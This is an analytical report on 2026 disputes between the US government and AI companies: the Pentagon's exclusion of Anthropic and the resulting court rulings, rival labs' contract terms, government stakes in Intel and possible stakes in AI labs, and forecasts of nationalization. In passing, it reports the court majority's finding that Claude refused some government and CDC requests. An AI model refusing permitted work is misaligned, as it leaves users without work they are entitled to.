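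Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, $100 million is about 0.025% of its 2025 revenue, which was more than $400 billion. xAI's owner, SpaceX, has much more government business to lose because it launches military satellites.

In the short run, the Pentagon probably needed Claude more than Anthropic needed the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in February that it had "exquisite capabilities". When he excluded the company a few days later, he ordered it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. But Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and several of Anthropic's competitors soon agreed to do classified work. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was therefore probably temporary.

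Anthropic stood to lose far more from exclusion than from the end of the contract. It gave the courts evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but even the low end of its estimates is more than a year's income from the contract.

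### The any-lawful-use demand

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human approval. The Pentagon granted the company's clearance and signed the July 2025 contract with those limits in place.

The two sides began to disagree that autumn, when they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered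 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put language permitting any lawful use into every contract for AI services. The department had already disagreed with one supplier over this condition.

Relations worsened over the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about how the operation had used Anthropic's technology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, who wrote that such questions created doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its technology's use in the raid.

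Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, while the Act would treat it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

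At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

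Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military and are also Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. It could have threatened Anthropic's ability to operate. Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs obeyed the president and withdrew or suspended Claude, although none of the three was involved in the dispute about weapons.

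The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and barred Anthropic's products from national security systems. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the department.

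### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
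| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The courts differed from the start about how much to defer to the Pentagon. In late March the San Francisco court blocked the government's measures while the case continued, and the administration appealed, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

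### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems.

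The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

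Judge Lin did not believe that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, because it had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude and continued to negotiate a contract after the designation, while the government was discussing uses for the company's newer model, Mythos. The Pentagon also admitted procedural errors. The law allows an exclusion only if milder measures are not reasonably available, but the Pentagon's records did not show which milder measures it had considered.

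Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, and the ruling did not require it to buy anything from Anthropic. Under the ruling, however, the department could not use section 3252 to order a boycott by contractors whose work had nothing to do with national security systems.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit case, No. 26-1049, depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read it as skilful control of a product, which requires neither deceit nor hostility, and read "deny", also in the law, as declining to allow something. A company can therefore be a supply-chain risk if it designs or trains a product not to do certain jobs. The majority wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the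 Range of Activities* (2026).

Anthropic had argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The appeals court majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In a 2025 incident that the government often cited, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

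The majority also found that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before choosing a complete break with Anthropic. The Pentagon had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires. The majority thought the lack of notice made no difference to the outcome, because Anthropic later saw the evidence, replied to it and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

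The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Its reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 about the dangers of AI weapons, and it acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

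Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. When the court heard the case in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported. She wrote that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it covers intentional subversion by deceptive means but not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce such terms is certain to meet the definition. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question.

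The majority's one good textual argument is that the 2018 law does not require an adversary and uses the milder word "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert", which suggests that Congress wanted to cover more. But software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products, so it is hard to see what the majority's reading leaves out. Henderson's reading gives the law a narrower and more natural purpose.

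The two rulings conflict mainly over motive. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, and said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. Each court's explanation of motive fits the measures it reviewed. The timing of the exclusion fits a dispute over a contract term, but a ban on Claude at the Treasury and a boycott by unrelated contractors go well beyond what such a dispute requires and look more like punishment.

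On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November, and the exclusion remained in force.

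### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

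These limits sound similar to Anthropic's but mostly repeat existing rules, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law might allow. OpenAI answered that its contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing and that it would keep control of its own technical safeguards. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company, but Anthropic's experience supports part of his point, since it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude on its networks.

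Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the any-lawful-use standard for classified systems. In April, press reports described a classified agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly discouraged domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

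Google had more freedom to refuse military work in 2018. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract, and the Pentagon did not label the company a security risk. Some employees of Google and OpenAI still oppose their companies' direction, and in March 2026 a group of them filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

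### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The exclusion did not stop the government from using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting any outside organization use the model, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House on 17 April. Around the same time, news reports indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

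The NSA is part of the Department of War, so one arm of the department was apparently adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest had orders to remove the company's products. Judge Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that the designation was not sincere. The conflict could also mean that officials disagreed with one another, or that they would accept a risk in a tool for finding software flaws that they would not accept in one that supports combat.

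The Cairo Review presumes that the NSA's reported search for weaknesses in Chinese networks was preparation for future offensive operations. Such preparation would not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, because the company's two limits concern Americans and autonomous weapons, and its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations. But the work is secret and the reports do not establish what terms apply to Mythos, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA follows them.

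### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is democratic, since voters choose the president and the Congress that writes the laws of war and surveillance, but nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, a commander would have to know which model was running in which system before giving a lawful order. Even a short list would be open to dispute, because people disagree about how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous.

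A dispute over these boundaries could arise in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack would not want to depend on a phone call to the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare doubted that the designation was legal but accepted that Claude raised some concerns about its vendor's reliability.

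Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice. The Pentagon was defending the principle that a supplier should not have a veto.

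Anthropic's best argument starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. Capital punishment is legal in much of the United States, but in 2016 Pfizer restricted the sale of its drugs to keep prisons from using them in executions. States could still look for other suppliers, and Anthropic likewise did not claim that it could stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with someone else's model. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, so its warning about reliability deserves some weight even from people who reject its moral views.

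A contract term that permits any lawful use is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. An agency can often buy records of Americans' movements and browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress wrote the relevant laws before this technology existed, so it did not choose to permit surveillance on that scale. On a classified network, government lawyers usually decide in secret what the law allows, so the term lets the executive branch, rather than Congress, decide much of what is permitted.

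These arguments are compatible as long as the military has other suppliers. The Pentagon can insist on its terms, Anthropic can refuse them, and the Pentagon can buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI. This supports ending the contract but not a boycott by companies with no military role in the dispute. The conflict is harder to avoid if one company has a model the military needs and nobody else can match. That company's refusal would then limit what the military could do, and the government would have a stronger reason to override it.

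## Government shareholdings, from Intel to the AI companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, an American chipmaker, in return for subsidies it had already awarded the company. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. No report of a signed deal with an AI company had appeared by early December 2026. A stake like the one in Intel would give the government part of an AI company's value but almost no formal say over its models.

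### What a share gives its owner

An ordinary share usually entitles its owner to any dividends the board decides to pay, and to a vote on who sits on the board and on big changes such as mergers. An investor with 10% of the votes can rarely elect a director without other investors' support, and learns little about the company that other investors don't. An investor who wants a guaranteed board seat, confidential information or a veto has to negotiate for it separately.

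A golden share gives the state a veto over certain company decisions, no matter how much of the company it owns. In the 1980s, British governments kept golden shares in companies they privatized, such as Rolls-Royce, to prevent foreign takeovers.

The table shows what each kind of holding would do to the four decision rights over an AI model.

| Decision right | Passive 10% | Golden share | Majority of the votes |
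|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Stays with the company | Government could block a transfer, if the veto covers it | Government can elect a board that hands them over |
| Release | Stays with the company | Government could block a release, if the veto covers it | Government's board decides |
| Access | Stays with the company | Government could block sales to some customers, if the veto covers them | Government's board decides |
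| Override of company rules | Stays with the company | Usually none | Government's board can rewrite the rules |

The last column depends on votes, so half of Anthropic's ordinary stock would not be enough while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes.

### How the Intel deal worked

The money came from two awards to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. One paid for new factories, and the other was part of Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, gives the amounts.

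| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants not yet paid | $5,695.0 million | 274.583 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3,174.8 million | 158.740 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869.8 million | 433.323 million | $20.47 |

Intel received the first $5.7 billion on 27 August 2025 and issued the matching shares. It put the other 158.7 million shares into escrow, where they stay until the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If some of that money never arrives, the government gets half the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.

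Trump said the United States paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. The shares were free if Intel would have received all of its grants without the deal, but if the government could lawfully have kept the money, it paid $20.47 a share, which was still below the market price.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, unless a vote would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. This voting rule mostly helps Intel's management. If all shares are voted and the government always backs the board with its 9.9%, an investor opposing the board needs about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win.

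The government also received warrants that let it buy up to 240.5 million newly issued Intel shares at $20 each over five years. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51%. At the late November 2026 price of $57.40, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $13.8 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear most of that $9 billion difference, so they have a strong reason to oppose selling the factories. The warrants probably influence Intel's strategy more than the government's votes do.

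In return, the government gave up much of the control that came with the original grants. Intel says it no longer has to reach project milestones before it is paid, share unusually high cash flows from the subsidized projects, or follow the grants' workforce rules beyond what the law requires. It still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on spending the money on dividends. A senator complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached". The complaint overlooks the warrants and the remaining limits, but the government did have more say over Intel's projects under the grants than it has as a shareholder.

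### How the government got Intel to agree

By March 2025 Intel had received only about $2.2 billion of its grants, and the Trump administration had put the rest on hold, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. When Tan went to the White House on 11 August, Trump asked him for 10% of the company. Trump told reporters afterwards, "He walked in wanting to keep his job," according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*.

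According to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could be useful to Intel, for instance with customers. The directors did not find the terms attractive, according to the board's minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

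The documents come from a lawsuit that Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, brought against the directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He calls the deal illegal and "extortionary", according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A federal judge in Delaware was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Intel had warned investors in 2025 that a court might find the deal unauthorized.

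### What the stake is worth

Intel's shares closed at a record $140.94 on 22 June 2026, making the government's stake worth about $61 billion. By 6 November the shares had fallen 60% and the stake was worth about $24 billion, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). At the end of November the stake was worth nearly $25 billion, $16 billion more than the subsidies the government had exchanged for it. These figures include the shares that Intel put into escrow, some of which the government may not yet own.

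In July Trump said the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months", but even at its peak the gain was about $52 billion. The gain also exists only on paper. Intel has not paid a dividend since it suspended payments in 2024, so the government will get no cash unless Intel resumes dividends or the government sells shares. The government has been free to sell since late August 2026, but only through offerings in which a group of banks distributes the shares widely.

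### The US Steel golden share

The government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. Fortune (2025) compares this deal with the one at Intel. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares, but U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants.

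The Trump administration soon used this power to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute. The government thus changed a management decision using a share with almost no financial value. It has not visibly done the same with its far more valuable stake in Intel.

The Illinois case also shows that a veto over closing a plant is in effect an order to keep it running. Similarly, if an AI company needed the president's consent to withdraw a model from a government customer, the president could make it keep supplying that customer. Such a requirement would have given the government much of what it sought from Anthropic when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

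Most of the government's other recent stakes are in companies that supply critical materials. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. After the Intel deal, the government agreed to take stakes in the mining companies Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals and the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. By June 2026 it had acquired stakes or golden shares in about a dozen companies.

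### From chips to AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest public stake in the big AI companies, 50%. A company can create such a stake by issuing new shares to the government, which lowers every existing owner's percentage without anyone having to sell. If a company has 950 million shares, issuing 50 million more would give the government 5%. To give it 50%, the company would have to issue 950 million new shares instead, which would halve everyone else's percentage.

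On 5 June 2026, days after Sanders set out his case, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump described this as making the public a partner in the AI revolution and said "It would be a beautiful thing". The next day, Chen (2026) relayed reports of talks with OpenAI in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, but noted that the details were not final.

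About a month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman had also talked with Sanders in the preceding weeks. Anthropic does not seem to have made a similar offer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that the two had not discussed a stake. Earlier reports had mentioned preliminary talks between officials and both companies about shares or profit-sharing. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's talks were only about profit-sharing.

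In the autumn, a drop in chip stocks raised the question of whether the government might have to rescue the industry. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) described Trump as still interested in stakes on 1 November and argued that such stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning group that monitors corporate influence on government, urged Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). From the right, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) compared a bailout to the bank rescues of 2008, which helped create the Tea Party movement.

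An AI company may have signed a deal in private by early December, but it seems unlikely. Trump announced the Intel stake the day the board approved it, and he would have had little reason to hide a bigger success.

The government's method at Intel would also be hard to repeat. It relied on $8.9 billion in grants that had been promised but not yet paid, and the leading AI labs had no comparable grants pending. OpenAI could volunteer the shares, but if an AI company refused, the government would need a law allowing a forced purchase and would have to pay compensation.

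### Why supporters want stakes

The main argument for a stake is that the public should share in the gains from AI. At Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each person in the United States. A 50% stake would be worth about $2,000 each. These are one-off sums, and the government could not sell its shares quickly without pushing down the price.

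A tax could raise similar amounts. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, and a 5% stake is a claim on 5% of what remains. Raising the tax rate on AI companies by about four percentage points would therefore bring in about the same share of their profits. One advantage of a stake is that the government benefits from a rising valuation before a company has made any profit to tax.

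Supporters also hope people will accept AI more readily if they own part of it. Lichtenberg describes growing unease about AI among Trump's voters and months of attacks on AI companies by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A stake would let Trump respond to both without regulating the industry. But few voters worried about losing a job would change their minds over a paper gain of $200, so the political benefit probably depends on a much larger stake or actual payments.

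A third aim is public influence over what the companies do. OpenAI's 5% would give the public little influence, because the nonprofit that controls OpenAI appoints its whole board. Even Sanders's 50% might not be enough unless the law also changed who elects the directors. Supporters who want influence should therefore care more about a stake's terms than its size. Those who only want to share the gains could use the kind of separate fund that Kalash recommends.

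### Adam Thierer's case against stakes

Writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argued against government stakes in June 2026. He considers full ownership and small stakes versions of the same mistake, because both are based on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competing companies.

Thierer first argues that nobody knows in advance which companies and techniques will succeed. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. In a market, this becomes clear as many of them try and fail. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies deserved support and which uses of AI were acceptable. Thierer thinks officials, though good at preserving what exists, are bad at this kind of discovery.

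He also expects companies to put more effort into pleasing politicians. He cites OECD reports that found political interference and patronage in state-owned enterprises. He then cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that regulators responsible for an industry come to confuse the public's interest with that of existing companies. In the late 1970s Kahn went to work at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only solution was to abolish it.

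Thierer's third argument is that America leads other countries in technology because of private investment and freedom to experiment, and that state direction would throw away this advantage to copy authoritarian governments. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue abroad, gave a more specific warning in its own filing that a large government shareholding could lead to restrictions under other countries' subsidy laws. An AI company that sells to foreign governments might have more trouble, because its customers would wonder who else could see their data.

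Thierer's last argument is that a government with a stake in an AI company could threaten free speech by pressuring the company over its models' output, since people use the models to get information and express themselves. He sees the Illinois steel plant as a precedent for such pressure. He also points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Even David Sacks, Trump's own technology adviser, has warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Thierer would rather rely on broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

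Much of Thierer's evidence is about regulation rather than small shareholdings. The Civil Aeronautics Board owned no airlines, and Carr's commission owns no broadcasters. If anything, these examples suggest that officials can do most of the damage he fears without the government owning any shares. He also groups Intel with U.S. Steel as companies in which the government has a direct stake or golden share, although the two holdings give it very different powers.

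His argument about favouritism is more convincing, especially if the government owned part of OpenAI and none of its competitors. The government would then profit from giving OpenAI a contract or delaying an Anthropic model. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this conflict. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove the reason to favour one of them, but the government would still gain by protecting them from newcomers, which is close to the problem Kahn described.

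### Does a small stake lead to control?

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick before announcing a sale of new shares in August 2026, and Lutnick approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The terms that Intel disclosed did not require the call. But chief executives often consult their largest investors before such a sale, and Lutnick approved even though it would reduce the government's percentage stake. A plan that Intel abandoned because officials disliked it would be stronger evidence of government control, but no such case has become public.

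A stake might also change how other companies behave. In Fortune (2025), Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute worried that technology companies would buy inferior Intel chips to please Trump. Shapiro had hinted at something similar when he told Intel that the administration's support could help with customers. The prospect of such help would give an AI company a reason to welcome the government as an investor, and perhaps to avoid quarrelling with it later.

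The government's stake in Intel was a result of its power over the company, not the source of it. Trump demanded Tan's resignation, and officials held back Intel's grants, before the government received any shares. In June 2026 officials took two of Anthropic's models offline without owning any of the company, and U.S. Steel kept its Illinois plant open because of a specific veto. Morales (2026), in *Lawsuit reveals Trump's alleged strong-arming of Intel*, also describes the reinstatement of Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive as presidential meddling in a private company.

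A small passive stake in an AI company would probably add little to the power officials already have through export controls, contracts and security rules. It would matter more if it came with a veto over particular decisions or, as at Intel, with warrants that made some decisions very expensive.

A rescue could lead to control much faster, because a company running out of money can hardly refuse the government's terms. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, while the government was still only a lender. By July, after a bankruptcy, the government owned about 61% of the new General Motors. An AI company that could not pay for its computing power would be in a similar position, whether or not the government already owned 5% of it.

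## Forecasts of which path governments will take

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Two months later, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would tighten its control over private labs step by step and take them over only as a last resort. Events up to December 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better, although Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. AI may also advance too fast for any government to keep up, in which case companies would keep making the main decisions.

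### The argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner predicts that a government project will take over frontier AI development, whether or not anyone likes it. He argues that AI will become decisive for military power, that officials will realize this in time, that private companies cannot keep it secure, and that only a government project will work.

He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, replied that a technology can be essential to the military without becoming a state project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private companies produce most of it and the government is just another customer. Armies protect their secrets by hiding only the last few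 steps of making a weapon, and nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the supply chain.

Whether governments nationalize frontier AI depends heavily on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. If a model is useless to an army without secret data and special tools, the state can guard those and leave the model in private hands. Hacking best supports Aschenbrenner's forecast, because Anthropic's Mythos can find software flaws without any classified information. Planning a battle depends much more on data that only the military has. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because, according to The Cairo Review, he recommends his company's chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

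Aschenbrenner expects officials to act in time, and he compares AI with Covid to explain why. In late February 2020 few American leaders took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects a frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacks critical systems on its own, to have a similar effect. But the public could see Covid filling hospitals, while the most important advances in AI happen inside companies. Others doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for that date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Progress since then has weakened that objection.

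Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to require a government project, and that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs may trigger it. Harris and Harris add that American data centres rely on important components made in China, many of which an adversary could compromise. But the government could help secure several private labs without merging them, and Hadshar and Davidson expect companies would have a huge financial incentive to meet very high security standards if the government set them. Tabarrok's point about hiding the last few steps applies less here, because anyone who steals the weights has a finished model.

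Aschenbrenner argues against lesser measures on the grounds that regulation is too slow for a crisis that changes every week. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 did take effect within hours, but it only restricted the use of finished models. Aschenbrenner is more concerned with decisions such as whether to postpone a training run, and in December 2026 no American official had clear authority to make such decisions.

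He calls the project inevitable, which is hard to justify for an argument with four uncertain premises. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. At 90% each, it would be 66%. The probability of a project could be higher than these figures, because the government might also start one for another reason, such as rescuing a bankrupt lab.

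### How his dated predictions have done

Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology have held up well. He expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would outperform people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

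He also predicted that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (quoted in Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The 24 months ended in June 2026 without public proof of such a leak, though a successful theft might well stay secret. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). A company can do this as a paying customer, so securing the stronger model's weights would not stop it.

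Aschenbrenner forecast that in 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would be sombre and officials would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A congressional commission had recommended one in November 2024, and by 2026 two Senate bills mentioned nationalization as an option to study. But by early December 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the researchers had not moved to a secure site. Several of the developments that he expected to lead to a project had occurred, and the government had responded with letters, contracts and voluntary accords.

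His forecast will be hard to score even in 2028, because he allowed for something that "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". Dubach nonetheless describes the forecast as predicting the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. The prediction came true in 2025 if large defence contracts are enough, but it was nowhere near true at the end of 2026 if the labs have to merge under government command.

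### The argument that governments will stop short

Cheng and Katzke expect officials to avoid a takeover because it would be expensive and disruptive, and other measures would give them most of what they want. In 2024 several companies that owned or controlled leading labs were worth more than $1 trillion each. Taking only the labs would be hard because companies such as Google had built them into the rest of their business. American policymakers had also favoured private competition since the 1980s, and many credited it with the country's lead in AI.

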